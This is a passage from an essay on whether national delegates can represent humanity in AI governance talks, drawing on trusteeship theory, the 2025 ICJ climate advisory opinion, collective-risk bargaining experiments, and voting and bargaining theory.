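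Even so, McCrudden denied that the duties are minimal, because they apply to any decision that may harm someone abroad. No ministry could hold a hearing for everyone affected by each of its regulations. The obvious remedy is to consult more when the possible harm is greater, but a government would then need some idea of the harm before it had consulted anyone.

### States as fiduciaries

Law professors Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent propose a more ambitious theory in *Fiduciaries of Humanity* (2016). They argue that states are fiduciaries. A fiduciary has discretion over another person's affairs and must use it loyally and carefully, like a guardian managing a child's inheritance. In their view, a state's authority to govern and represent its people depends on whether it fulfills its duties, especially those concerning human rights.

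The legal scholar Frédéric Megret finds three claims in Criddle and Fox-Decent's book. The first is that a state is a fiduciary for its own population, which few people would dispute. The second, that international law makes it one, is less usual. The third, which he calls radical, is that states have fiduciary duties to humanity at large. He also points out that most lawyers start with the state's power and look for ways to restrain it, whereas Criddle and Fox-Decent start with the state's duties and derive its authority from them.

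A delegate's full powers come from her government, and on this theory her government can speak for its people only if it meets certain duties. Her mandate therefore depends on those duties being met. In practice, a conference accepts a delegate whose papers are in order. If it examined each government's human rights record first, it would have to turn many delegates away.

The theory also has trouble with divided loyalty. A child's guardian may not favour the neighbours' children, however deserving they are. Some fiduciaries, such as pension fund trustees, do serve people with competing interests, but the law expects them to be even-handed. A state that had to be even-handed between citizens and foreigners could no longer put its citizens first, and it is hard to imagine any government agreeing to that. If it owes foreigners something less, its duty to them starts to look like Benvenisti's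 duty to listen and weigh. A review by Tamrat (2017) also found that states' pursuit of their individual interests frustrates the ideals the book describes.

In *R2H and the Prospects For Peace*, David Luban (2018) drew on Benvenisti to defend a "responsibility to humanity" that focuses on the gravest dangers. The post-war order expected each state to protect human rights at home. Luban thinks this cannot cope with threats that cross borders, such as pandemics, cyberattacks on power grids, and automated defences that could escalate a conflict at machine speed. He concludes that states must consider outsiders' interests, especially everyone's shared interest in controlling these threats. A delegate could defend this responsibility to a sceptical minister more easily than a general duty to humanity, because it also protects her compatriots.

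### "Trustees of humanity" at the International Court of Justice

The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, recently used Benvenisti's phrase in an opinion on climate change, which makes the idea harder for a minister to dismiss as merely academic. Vanuatu sought the opinion after a campaign by young people in the Pacific, and the General Assembly requested it in 2023. According to IISD's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025), a briefing from an environmental research institute, 96 states and 11 international organisations spoke at the hearings, and the judges adopted the opinion unanimously.

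Paragraph 156 of the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), delivered on 23 July, discusses intergenerational equity, or fairness between generations. The judges wrote that this principle expresses the idea that "present generations are trustees of humanity", with the task of preserving dignified living conditions and passing them on. The trustees here are everyone now alive, and the beneficiaries are people who come later. Benvenisti had argued that states are trustees for foreigners, but the judges did not say that.

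Paragraph 157 then limits the legal force of fairness between generations, which guides the interpretation of existing rules but cannot displace them. States must have "due regard" for the interests of future generations when they consider, adopt and carry out policies to meet their existing obligations. As a contributor to Völkerrechtsblog, a German international law blog, put it, the principle does not establish an obligation of its own.

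Caroline Foster, in *Due Regard for Future Generations*, thinks that due regard may come to include a procedural duty to analyse the interests of the people a state owes it to. That would be close to Benvenisti's duty to take foreigners into account. But she thinks the Court underplayed future generations. Its vice-president, Julia Sebutinde, wrote separately that it should have affirmed that states have obligations to future generations. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights had gone further in its own climate opinion earlier that year, grounding human rights partly in "humanity as a moral and legal community that endures over time" (quoted in International Law Blog's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Future Generations*, 2026).

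Two of the Court's other findings matter more to delegates than the famous phrase. The judges held that states have a duty to cooperate to protect the environment under customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law. A state must make good-faith efforts towards some appropriate form of collective action, though it need not conclude a treaty, and it may not present its actions as purely voluntary and closed to scrutiny by others. The title of a 2026 book by Criddle and Fox-Decent, *Mandatory Cooperation Under International Law*, describes this part of the opinion well. A climate delegate instructed to stall every proposal can warn her ministry that it may be putting the country in breach of the law.

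In paragraphs 439 to 443, the judges also held that the obligation to protect the climate from emissions is *erga omnes*, meaning that a state owes it to the international community as a whole. Normally, a state that breaks a rule answers to the state it has injured, but any state may complain about a breach of this obligation, even if it has suffered no damage. An undamaged state can demand that the conduct stop and that the offender compensate the victims, but it cannot claim compensation for itself.

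Benvenisti (2026), in *Trustees of Humanity*, found a "striking convergence" between the opinion and his theory. He argued that the judges supported his theory by rejecting a purely domestic view of sovereigns' responsibilities and by requiring states to take others into account. He also argued that trusteeship can determine when states' obligations on emissions began, which the judges left open. The first argument is sound but limited, because the judges based the duties to cooperate and to prevent harm on treaties and custom. A state can therefore accept everything they said about those duties without believing that it is anyone's trustee.

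### From the atmosphere to AI

The opinion is advisory and therefore not binding, but states must still obey the treaties and customary rules it describes. Because it concerns climate, it applies directly to AI only through the greenhouse gases from generating data centres' electricity, which governments must regulate like any other emissions. Applying it to dangerous models or autonomous weapons means arguing by analogy.

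The duty to prevent harm is the easiest part to transfer to AI. It grew out of the Corfu Channel case of 1949, which had nothing to do with the environment. The Court held Albania responsible after mines in its waters damaged British warships, on the principle that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to injure another state. That principle also fits a government that ignores a criminal group using AI to attack foreign hospitals. The link between cause and victim would be much more direct than it is for carbon dioxide emissions.

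The Court also explained that a careful state regulates private companies as well as its own agencies, assesses risks before acting, and notifies and consults other states where an activity could seriously harm them. It must do more when harm is more likely or would be more serious, and it may not use scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay. Nearly all of this would make sense in a treaty on testing AI models. A delegate who wanted her government to accept the three-day reporting rule could point out that customary law already requires states to notify one another of environmental risks in some circumstances.

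The stringent standard that the judges set for climate is harder to apply to AI. They justified it by saying that the risk was scientifically "indisputably established", relying on decades of reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Experts disagree far more about the risk of losing control of advanced AI, and the UN's scientific panel on AI is new. But the judges also said that new knowledge can raise the standard, so the panel's findings could eventually have legal as well as political weight. Before then, states would probably argue about when they first knew enough, as they did at the climate hearings.

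The duty to cooperate would also be weaker for AI. Its general basis is the UN Charter, which commits states to cooperate on many kinds of international problems. But the judges called it customary law only for the protection of the environment, where they could cite many treaties and declarations. AI has no treaty comparable to the UN climate convention, to which almost every state belongs. A delegate can cite the Charter to argue that her country should negotiate seriously about AI, but she would be exaggerating if she said the Court had already held this.

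It is less certain still that states owe duties on AI to the whole international community. The judges reasoned that all states have a common interest in protecting shared parts of the environment, such as the atmosphere and the high seas. An AI model, by contrast, belongs to a company and runs on servers inside a state's borders. A lawyer could reply that states share an interest in avoiding a catastrophe, whoever owns the machine that causes it. The judges left some room for this argument when they wrote that rules on "global common goods, such as the climate system" may create duties of this kind, since "such as" implies that there are other common goods.

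Human rights law might protect individuals abroad from a state's AI policy, but the opinion offers little help here. In *Caution and Silence*, Jamali criticises the Court for avoiding the question of whether human rights obligations apply beyond a state's borders.

### Trusteeship and empire

Powerful states have claimed to act for humanity before, often while taking other people's land. The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel wrote in 1758 that the earth belongs to mankind in general, and used the idea to justify colonies. He thought Europeans "too closely pent up at home" could lawfully settle land that its inhabitants did not constantly use. Benvenisti himself sets out this history. In Berlin in 1885, European governments agreed on rules for dividing up Africa and professed concern for the "moral and material well-being" of the people who lived there. After the First World War, the League of Nations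 described a new form of colonial rule as trusteeship.

Benvenisti replies that his theory limits what states may do and gives them no new powers. Colonial trustees claimed a right to enter other countries and run them, whereas under his theory states must let foreigners into their decision-making, and the countries whose choices affect the most people must listen the most. He prefers the word "trusteeship" to "stewardship" because its colonial history reminds everyone to be suspicious. People should not have confidence in a trustee, he argues, so the trustee must prove that it is serving them. He adds that Gandhi, who knew how empires had used the word, still asked the rich to act as trustees for the poor.

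McCrudden still worried that because the duties are the same for all states, Haiti would owe them to the United States as well as the other way round. Benvenisti had also asked whether it was in weak states' interests to cling to a nineteenth-century idea of sovereignty, which sounded paternalistic to McCrudden. A strong state might exploit a weak state's duty to give foreigners a voice, since American companies can afford to send lawyers to Port-au-Prince but few Haitians can afford to send them to Washington.

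AI could easily revive the older version of trusteeship. A government whose companies build the most capable models might say it holds them in trust for mankind and must therefore decide who else may have them. If it has not consulted other countries, and they cannot examine its reasons, it is claiming the kind of authority the powers at Berlin claimed, even if it is right that some models are too dangerous to spread. Benvenisti's version at least gives a Kenyan or Bolivian delegate grounds to demand a hearing.

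### Who can hold the trustee to account?

Beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can take a dishonest trustee to court and have her replaced, but humanity can do neither. McCrudden also sees no historical evidence that humanity ever authorised states to hold territory on its behalf, and notes that no foreign or international court could enforce Benvenisti's duties. A delegate would notice the lack of enforcement. The lack of authorisation is less serious, because two of Benvenisti's three grounds do not depend on who first gave states their land.

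Other states can sometimes enforce these duties. Gambia sued Myanmar at the International Court of Justice over the treatment of the Rohingya, a persecuted minority, although Gambia had suffered no injury. In 2022 the judges let the case proceed because every party to the Genocide Convention has an interest in seeing the others obey it. But that convention gives the Court jurisdiction. Without such a treaty, a state usually has to consent before another can sue it there, and neither the United States nor China accepts the Court's general jurisdiction. The Court noted in its climate opinion that individuals cannot bring claims themselves unless a particular treaty allows it, so people harmed by a foreign AI system would have to find a government willing to take up their case.

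McCrudden thinks other arguments for considering outsiders may do more good. His example is Britain's dispute with the European Court of Human Rights over whether prisoners may vote. He suggests that British defiance encouraged worse governments to defy the court too, and that Britain had its own reasons to care, because it benefits from stable neighbours and had promised to obey the court's judgments. A delegate could similarly argue that if her country exempts its own companies from safety tests, its rivals will do the same and her compatriots will be less safe. A minister who has no interest in being humanity's trustee may well listen to that argument.

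Without an outside judge, each state decides for itself how much weight foreigners deserve and whether it has given them enough. A government can hold a consultation and then do what it had always intended to do. Criddle and Fox-Decent take this danger seriously. *The Internal Morality of International Law* (Fox-Decent and Criddle 2018), which restates their theory, gives a central place to a prohibition on unilateralism, which means roughly that no state may impose its own terms on its equals. The International Court likewise said that whether a serious risk exists, and what care it demands, should be settled "objectively". Governments have not yet given anyone the authority to settle these questions for AI. They could still publish their reasons for rejecting a foreign objection, so that other delegations and the UN's scientific panel could look for errors. Requiring them to do this would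 make a sham consultation more embarrassing but would not prevent one.

### Being heard and being represented

If these problems were solved and every state did what Benvenisti asks, a delegate could treat the effects of her country's policy on outsiders as an ordinary part of her job. She could report them to her ministry, insist on a reasoned answer, and accept amendments that help other countries without making her own worse off. She would be acting within her mandate, because she would be helping her state meet its own obligation.

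Giving foreigners a right to be heard would not make the delegate their representative. When a town plans a waste incinerator near its boundary, its council may have to hear objections from the next town and take them seriously. The council still represents only its own residents, and people in the next town cannot vote it out. Similarly, the delegate's government would still decide how much foreigners' evidence counts. People not yet born cannot attend a hearing, so somebody has to guess what they would say.

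If a delegate's government ignores its duty to listen, other countries have grounds to complain, but the delegate is still bound by her instructions. A hospital in Nairobi that relies on an AI company's model may get a fair hearing from that government, but it still needs Kenya's delegate to argue its case.

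## How do people behave when they bargain on behalf of a group?

A delegate who is free to consider outsiders may still ignore them when she bargains for her own side. Researchers can rarely watch diplomats make decisions, so they have mostly studied students playing for small sums of real money, either for themselves or on behalf of others. A few researchers have also surveyed and tested people who work on climate policy.

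### The collective-risk game

Many of these experiments use a game that imitates climate talks. In a typical version, six players each receive €40. In each of ten rounds, every player pays €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, then sees what the others paid but not who they are. If the fund reaches €120 by the end, the players keep whatever money they have left. If it falls short, they have a 90 percent chance of losing all the money they have left.

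A player who pays €2 every round pays a fair share of €20 in total. If everyone does this, each goes home with €20. If nobody pays anything, each goes home with only €4 on average. But a player would take home even more than €20 by paying less than the fair share and leaving the others to make up the difference.

The game is an easy test of whether people will serve a common good, because nobody disputes the danger or the cost of avoiding it, and missing the target hurts everyone.

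### Six people, eighteen people or six representatives

Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016), in *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, ran the game with 630 students from five German universities. Some groups had six people playing for themselves. Others had eighteen people playing for themselves, and the target rose to €360. The rest had the same size and target, but the researchers divided them into six "countries" of three. One person from each country played with all of its €120 while the other two watched, and all three shared whatever was left. A fair share of the target was €20 a person in every group.

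Each group played three games. A computer picked the first representatives at random. After the first and second games, each country voted on whether to keep its representative, and in most groups the candidates wrote short pledges about how they would play. The table shows how many of the 15 groups of each kind reached the target.

| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six individuals | 9 | 9 | 13 |
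| Eighteen individuals | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Six representatives | 5 | 9 | 10 |

The first game is the best evidence of how being a representative affects people's behavior, because the representatives were chosen at random. With so few groups, the gap between nine successes and five could easily be luck. But the representatives also paid in significantly less, relative to the target, than six people playing for themselves. Milinski and colleagues think that acting for a watching group made them more competitive, as earlier psychological research had suggested. Each representative also handled three times as much money, which may have made her more careful with it.

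Over all three games, the representatives again gave less than the groups of six, and their countries earned less per person. In both later games, though, the representatives reached the target more often than groups of eighteen people deciding for themselves. That difference was not statistically significant, but there is independent evidence that group size matters. Wang, Jusup and colleagues (2020), in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, ran a similar game without representatives in Kunming, China. When the players could not communicate, just over half of the groups of three reached the target, but only about a tenth of the groups of eleven did.

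Representatives may therefore be worse than individuals at protecting a common interest and still be useful, because eight billion people cannot negotiate directly and representatives reduce the number who have to agree. Milinski and colleagues speculate that representatives would help much more in groups as large as real countries, which is plausible but well beyond anything they tested.

### Elected for giving less

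After the first game, the representatives who won re-election had paid in significantly less than those who lost. After the second game there was only a tendency in that direction, but people who had pledged to pay less than their share were over-represented among the winners. Those winners generally kept their word. In 42 cases a country re-elected a representative who had underpaid, and in 34 of them she underpaid again.

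People mostly voted for someone who would do what they would have done themselves. Players whose own pledges were selfish voted for selfish candidates 71 percent of the time, while those with fair pledges voted for fair candidates 79 percent of the time.

Selfish representatives often avoided the loss because fair players made up for what they held back. In one group of six individuals, three players paid a total of €44 instead of their fair share of €60, and the other three covered the missing €16. Everyone avoided the loss, but the players who had underpaid kept about €25 each on average, while those who had covered for them kept about €15. Across all the groups, fair players made up the whole shortfall in 73 of 135 games.

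Milinski and colleagues call this extortion, although players in the game could not threaten each other. They mean that a player earns more than the others, that the others still do best as a group by reaching the target, and that the player behaves this way consistently. The term comes from game theory, where William Press and Freeman Dyson described extortionate strategies for a two-player game in 2012.

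In the simplest mathematical version, an extortioner pays a fixed fraction *s* of the others' average payment in the previous round, where *s* is less than 1. Over a long game, the extortioner's total payment *xᵢ* is then about *s* times the others' average total *x₋ᵢ*, or *xᵢ ≈ s·x₋ᵢ*. Suppose *s* is one half and there are six players. If the other five pay about €22 each, the extortioner pays about €11 and the fund reaches €120. The five keep about €18 each and the extortioner keeps about €29. The five may resent this, but they can expect only €4 each if they refuse to pay anything.

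Milinski and colleagues conclude that extortion helps to prevent disaster. Fair players raised their contributions over the three games, while selfish players did not. But the comparison is with selfish players who do nothing to encourage others to pay, and a group with more fair players would not have needed anyone to make up a shortfall. Extortion also works only if others can make up the shortfall. Countries can cut their emissions further when a neighbour refuses to cut its own, but if a country refuses to test its own AI models for dangerous abilities, extra tests elsewhere may be a poor substitute.

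### Listening to the less generous adviser

Constituents can make a representative less cooperative even when they have no power to remove her. In *Delegation and public pressure in a threshold public goods game*, İriş, Lee and Tavoni (2019) studied this with 224 students at Sogang University in Korea. Four teams each received 120 laboratory dollars per round and made a single contribution towards a target of 240. If they missed it, they faced a 55, 75 or 95 percent chance of losing nine-tenths of what they had kept. In half of the six rounds, the players knew only that the target was equally likely to be 190 or 290.

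Some participants played alone. Others played in teams of three, which elected a representative for the whole session and split the earnings equally. In some teams, the representative moved to a separate room and decided alone. In others, her teammates sat behind her, and each sent her a note suggesting how much to pay. The notes were not binding, and teammates could not see what she wrote on her decision sheet. A representative who cared only about money had no reason to play differently from an individual.

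Groups whose representatives decided alone contributed about 17 laboratory dollars less than groups of individuals, a difference that could be due to chance. When teammates were present and sent notes, groups contributed about 51 dollars less, a statistically significant difference equal to roughly a fifth of the target.

The representatives mostly followed the less generous of their two teammates' suggestions, and the more generous one had no significant effect. At least one teammate recommended paying nothing in 93 of 192 decisions, and in 63 of those the representative paid nothing. In the groups where representatives decided alone, the researchers also collected teammates' opinions but did not pass them on. Those opinions were about as generous as the notes sent to representatives in the other groups, so being able to advise the representative had not made teammates less generous.

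Because the notes and the teammates arrived together, the teammates' presence might explain part of the effect. İriş and colleagues suspect that regret explains why the lower suggestion mattered more. A representative who ignores a cautious teammate and then misses the target knows exactly how much of the team's money she could have saved. The researchers show that a mathematical model of regret fits this behaviour, but they did not measure what the representatives felt.

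Gender, field of study and attitude to risk helped to predict what people paid when they played for themselves or represented a team in private. These traits no longer made a significant difference once teammates were sending notes. Choosing a bolder or kinder representative may therefore matter less than one would hope if her constituents can send her messages while she bargains.

Suppose our delegate has no firm instructions on the clause about reporting AI accidents. The technology ministry advises her to concede nothing, and the government's AI safety institute advises her to accept the clause. If diplomats behave like the Korean students, the ministry's advice will influence her more.

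### One leader for everyone

Acting for others affects cooperation differently in different games. In an earlier version of their paper, İriş and colleagues (2015) reviewed experiments in which people became less cooperative when they played for a team or in front of one. Several used the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by betraying the other but both end up worse off if both do it. In a game where two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, people cooperated more when they acted for a team. Bargaining over which of two acceptable technical standards to adopt is closer to the second game, so national loyalty may harm cooperation less there.

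Representatives' behavior also depends on whom they decide for. İriş and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment by Hamman, Weber and Woon in which nine players elected one person to set everybody's contribution to a common project. Most groups chose a generous leader, who made everyone, including herself, contribute the maximum. In a 2018 experiment by Kocher, Tan and Yu, nine players formed three teams, and each team chose a representative. The representatives tended to treat their teammates equally, but the teams contributed different amounts and the total declined over time.

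Those two experiments were not designed as a matched pair, but it makes sense that voters who want a common project would prefer someone generous when she can commit everyone, and someone tougher when she can commit only them. A leader of all nine players sets everyone's contributions, so she knows the others will match her generosity. A team's representative may just be committing her teammates to pay for someone else. State delegates are in the team representative's position, while an official appointed to serve every country might be closer to the single leader, if states gave that official any power to decide.

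Some researchers have replaced the human representative with software. *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (2021) reports that people cooperated more when they played the game through autonomous agents. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) also had people program agents to play for them. A software agent is a poor model of a diplomat, who might be embarrassed to disappoint compatriots.

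### What climate negotiators call fair

Diplomats who want their country to pay less tend to argue that a proposal is unfair rather than admit their motive, and they can usually choose from several respectable ideas of fairness. *On the Self-interested Use of Equity in International Climate Negotiations* (Lange, Löschel and colleagues, 2009) investigates whether governments favour the idea that costs them least.

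In 2004 the researchers emailed about 1,500 people involved in climate policy, and 230 took part. The respondents judged how strongly each of four parties would support four rules for sharing the burden of cutting emissions. One of the parties combined China with the G77, a large bloc of developing countries. Separately, the researchers used data from an energy model to estimate what each rule would cost each party in 2020. In the table, the first figure is that cost as a percentage of GDP, with gains shown as negative, and the second is the share of respondents who expected strong support for the rule.

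| Rule | EU | Russia | United States | G77 and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal emissions per person | 0.334; 40% | 0.749; 31% | 0.687; 36% | −0.423; 60% |
| Equal percentage cuts | 0.064; 51% | 0.047; 54% | 0.072; 61% | 0.042; 29% |
| Costs in proportion to emissions | 0.044; 78% | 0.081; 43% | 0.062; 41% | 0.055; 61% |
| Costs in proportion to GDP | 0.056; 56% | 0.056; 53% | 0.056; 30% | 0.056; 66% |

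Respondents expected the EU and Russia to give more support to rules that cost them less. The pattern was less clear for the United States, but Lange and colleagues still found a significant link between higher cost and lower expected support. They found no such link for the G77 and China, perhaps because respondents were thinking of past emissions, which came mostly from rich countries, or because the bloc's members have such different interests.

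Respondents from the EU were also kinder about their own side's motives. Of these respondents, 52 percent thought self-interest played an important role in the EU's position, while 97 percent thought the same of the position of the G77 and China. Among respondents from the G77 and China, 71 percent thought the same of the EU's position and 75 percent of their own.

The survey measured what people believed about governments' positions, and only 18 percent of those who gave their background had negotiated at one of the annual UN climate conferences. It also cannot distinguish a cynical delegate from one who has sincerely persuaded herself, as Eban may have done when his conscience favoured the policy that suited Israel. Either way, when a delegate says that a rule for AI is the only fair one, other delegations have good reason to work out what her country would lose under the alternatives.

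### Fair-minded people, tougher delegations

In *Do Equity Preferences Matter in Climate Negotiations?*, Dannenberg, Sturm and Vogt found no sign that diplomacy attracts selfish people. The 116 participants in their 2007 online experiment had all been involved in climate policy, and about three-quarters worked for national governments.

In one task, participants chose between taking $200 while a stranger got nothing and splitting the money so that both received the same amount. They made this choice 22 times, with the equal amount rising from $0 to $210 each. Someone with the group's average score would give up the $200 once the equal amount reached about $82 each. In a comparable experiment with students, someone with the average score would have needed about $129 each. A second task measured how much participants disliked being worse off than the other person. Most did not mind at all,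 but the group as a whole minded more on average than the students did.

These participants may not be typical, since only 8 percent of the people invited took part. The averages also exclude about a third of the participants, whose answers to the $200 task did not fit the researchers' model. The comparison with students is shaky too, because more than 60 percent of the students were studying economics or business, and economists tend to be less generous in such games.

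The participants then imagined a group of their country's representatives facing the same choices at a climate conference. On the $200 task, nearly 40 percent expected the representatives to keep more for themselves than the participants had kept, while about one in eight expected them to keep less. Of the 17 people who most disliked being worse off than someone else, eight expected the delegation to be more selfish than they were, and none expected it to be less selfish. These are guesses about colleagues, but most of the participants had attended such conferences.

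The final version of the study, *Do Equity Preferences Matter for Climate Negotiators?* (2010), reports no significant differences between regions in how much participants disliked inequality. Dannenberg and colleagues concluded that national interests explain regions' different approaches to climate change more than different concerns about equity do. If they are right, replacing all delegates with more fair-minded people would change little unless their instructions also changed.

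### From student games to diplomacy

The student representatives had no binding orders. The Korean ones could ignore their notes, and the German ones answered for their choices only at the next vote. A diplomat whose ministry has told her to refuse a clause will normally refuse it, whatever her temperament. The experiments therefore mainly suggest how she might act where her instructions leave her a choice, and how the people who write those instructions might act. The German representatives had to win elections, so they resemble a minister more than a career official. A minister who expects voters to punish generosity can instruct a delegate to concede little, even if the delegate has never stood for office.

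Diplomats can also talk to each other for weeks, whereas the representatives in Germany could only watch each other's payments. Talking might help a lot. In the Kunming experiment, Wang and colleagues let some groups exchange anonymous answers to a few yes-or-no questions about their mood and expectations. The success rate rose from just over 50 percent to over 90 percent in groups of three, and from about 10 percent to about 20 percent in groups of eleven. The researchers got similar results in northern China and with volunteers from 33 countries. But all of these players represented only themselves. When the Korean representatives announced how much they planned to pay, their pledges had no detectable effect on what the other teams contributed.

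The student countries were equally rich and had the same amount to lose, unlike the United States and Tuvalu in talks about AI. Real delegates also disagree about how large the danger is. In the Korean experiment, representatives paid significantly less when the target was uncertain, but only if their teammates were present and sending notes. Governments are very uncertain about what it would take to prevent an AI disaster, so a delegate who answers to nervous ministries may be especially reluctant to commit them to anything expensive.

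Everyone who could lose money in these games either played or had a representative who did. No group had to decide whether to pay to protect unrepresented people, so the experiments cannot show whether a representative would make a sacrifice for them. Even with only their own side's money to protect, five of the 15 groups of representatives in Germany missed the target on their third attempt.

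## Can national positions be combined into a common good?

Even if every delegate at the conference on testing AI models reports her country's interest accurately, the conference must still combine a hundred national positions into one decision, a step theorists call aggregation. Whether the decision represents humanity depends on how the conference combines the positions and whose interests they reflect.

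### Rousseau and the great city of the world

The Genevan philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau asked how the citizens of a single state could find their common good. In *Whether the General Will Is Fallible*, a chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762), he distinguished the will of all, which is only the sum of what people want for themselves, from the general will, which "considers only the common interest". He proposed finding the general will by taking away "the pluses and minuses that cancel one another" from the will of all and keeping what remains.

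Suppose ten governments each want AI companies to report serious accidents, but each also wants an exemption for its own companies. A treaty that added up their demands would have ten exemptions and be useless. But nine of the ten governments oppose any given exemption, so the exemptions cancel out and the reporting rule remains. *La distinction rousseauiste entre volonté de tous et volonté générale* quotes Joshua Cohen (1986), who read Rousseau in much this way. In Cohen's reading, the general will chooses the cooperative outcome of a game in which everyone can gain, while the will of all is the worse outcome that players reach without cooperating.

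Rousseau thought the method would work only if citizens made up their own minds. Once they form factions, he warned, there are no longer as many votes as people, "but only as many as there are associations", and the result is less general. If one faction outgrows all the others, the result is only its private opinion. He conceded that if factions must exist, they should be numerous and equal. An international conference consists entirely of such associations. They are numerous, but states such as the United States and Tuvalu are far from equal.

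Rousseau had already applied the idea to states in *A Discourse on Political Economy* (1755). A state's will is general for its own members, but for foreigners it becomes "a particular and individual will", so a well-governed republic can fight an unjust war. He also imagined a "great city of the world", with states and peoples as its members and the law of nature as its general will. He ranked a person's duty as a human being above her duty as a citizen, but thought self-interest works against this ranking and grows stronger as the group gets smaller. On this view, even a delegate who reports her nation's will perfectly brings the conference one more private interest. The delegates can then count the positions, bargain over them, or try to change them by persuasion.

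### Counting votes

Three countries of 100 people each are choosing between X, which lets companies release AI models without outside tests, and Y, which requires the tests. Each country's delegate votes for the option most people in her country prefer.

| Country | Prefer X | Prefer Y | Delegate's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 51 | 49 | X |
| B | 51 | 49 | X |
| C | 0 | 100 | Y |
| Total | 102 | 198 | X wins, two to one |

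X wins although 198 of the 300 people prefer Y. No delegate has misreported anything, but the conference doesn't count the votes of the 49 people in A and the 49 in B who prefer Y. With many countries of equal size, X could win with the support of little more than a quarter of the people, since it needs just over half of them in just over half of the countries.

Voting theorists call this the referendum paradox. Lahrach and Merlin (2010), in *Assessing the probability of the referendum paradox*, give the example of the American presidential election of 2000, which George W. Bush won with about 540,000 fewer votes than Al Gore. They also report that, in theory, with many districts of equal size, the paradox occurs about 20.5 percent of the time if every voter tosses a coin, and about 16.5 percent of the time if voters in the same district tend slightly to agree with each other. These models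 describe districts within one country, so we shouldn't expect the same rates among states, whose populations can differ much more. But they suggest that results like the three-country example are not rare.

Giving larger countries more votes would not change the result for A, B and C, which are the same size. Each delegation could divide its votes in proportion to its people's views, 51 to 49, but that amounts to a direct vote of all 300 people, and governments do not send delegates to support both sides.

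Where countries differ in size, *On the Democratic Weights of Nations* examines what weights would give every citizen equal influence. Suppose a conference is choosing how many days companies have to report an accident, and each delegate puts forward the middle preference in her country. A citizen affects the result only if her preference is that middle one and her delegate is decisive. Her chance of being in the middle shrinks as her country's population grows, so her delegate's chance of being decisive should rise in proportion to population. This assumes that preferences follow the same pattern in every country. By that standard, giving Tuvalu and India one vote each is badly unfair to Indians. But voting by population would give India and China together about a third of all votes, and many smaller states would probably refuse to take part.

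With three options, there may be no majority position. Suppose A prefers a pause in training large models, then compulsory tests, then voluntary reporting. B prefers tests, then reporting, then a pause. C prefers reporting, then a pause, then tests. A pause beats tests by two votes to one, tests beat reporting, and reporting beats a pause. If the chair puts the pause against tests first and the winner against reporting, reporting wins. If she starts with tests against reporting, the pause wins. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century. The economist Kenneth Arrow later proved that the problem is general. No method of combining rankings of three or more options can work for every set of rankings, respect unanimous preferences and compare any two options only by how voters rank those two, unless it makes one voter a dictator.

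Votes also don't measure how much people care. The 51 people in A may find X slightly more convenient, while the people of C may be afraid for their lives.

### Striking a deal

Bargaining can take strength of feeling into account. C's delegate could offer A a better trade deal in return for its vote, and A's government might well accept, since 49 of its 100 people wanted Y anyway. The majority that lost the count would then get Y. But this works only if C can offer something A wants.

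A deal can leave every state better off and still be lopsided. Suppose a large country's AI company wants to train a medical model on a small country's hospital records, and the finished product would earn the two countries $100 million a year. Without a deal, the large country could buy worse records elsewhere and earn $60 million, while the small one would earn $10 million from an older product. Cooperation is worth an extra $30 million. If they split that equally, the large country gets $75 million and the small one $25 million. The mathematician John Nash's 1950 solution to the bargaining problem gives the same answer. The solution is the pair of incomes *x* and *y* that maximises (*x* − 60)(*y* − 10), where *x* + *y* = 100.

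If the large country then finds a better supplier and could earn $80 million on its own, the same formula cuts the small country's income to $15 million. The small country's records are as useful as before and its people are no less ill, but it gets less because the large country needs the deal less.

Now suppose many of the records belong to stateless refugees living in the small country. The deal exposes them to the government they fled, causing them $40 million in harm. The two states gain $30 million between them, so the deal leaves people $10 million worse off overall. Yet both delegates can truthfully report that every party to the talks gained. Giving every affected government a seat would make no difference, because the refugees have no government to represent them.

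Even a deal that would benefit everyone can fail if governments try to benefit without contributing, or if they worry that a rival will gain more.

### Changing minds

In *Let's Argue!* (2000), the German political scientist Thomas Risse distinguished bargaining from arguing. Bargainers treat their interests as settled and trade threats and promises, while people who argue are willing to change their minds and try to reach a consensus based on reasons. If a delegate threatens to cut another country's aid, its government needs to know only whether she can do it, but if she claims that a type of AI accident will soon recur abroad, the government can ask whether her claim is true.

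Risse thought arguing requires some shared understanding of the world and a willingness to treat the other speakers as equals. Arguing is more likely when governments are unsure of their interests, know little about their situation, or see that their differences prevent a good solution to a problem they all recognise. AI talks often meet these conditions, since few governments know what advanced AI will do to them. But uncertainty may also make delegates cautious, as it did the Korean students whose teammates were sending them notes.

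Risse found that in the talks on German unification at the end of the Cold War, the two sides settled who would get what only after agreeing on the principle of self-determination. He added that arguing in world politics is almost always mixed with other behaviour, such as bargaining.

Nicole Deitelhoff (2009) found more evidence of arguing in the talks that created the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. The International Law Commission's 1994 draft would have let the Security Council keep many cases from the court. That suited the Council's permanent members, and many other governments were willing to accept a fairly weak court. Four years later, at a conference in Rome, 120 states voted for a court with an independent prosecutor, whose cases the Council could suspend for only a year at a time. Seven voted against,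 including the United States and China, and 21 abstained.

If bargaining power had decided the negotiations, they would probably have ended differently. In *The Discursive Process of Legalization*, Deitelhoff credited the outcome to a group of mostly small and medium-sized states that worked with campaign groups to persuade other governments. They held regional meetings and discussed the court as a matter of legal principle, which made it harder for powerful states to settle matters by pressure. She called such settings "islands of persuasion" because most of international politics offers poor conditions for arguing.

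States without a veto on the Security Council had an obvious reason to want a court that the Council could not control, just as Malta had a reason to want a share of the seabed. A sceptic would say that moral language often covers such interests. But this interest alone does not explain why so many changed their position, because those states had no veto in 1994 either. Some of the change had domestic causes. Britain, for example, moved towards the stronger court after Labour won the 1997 election.

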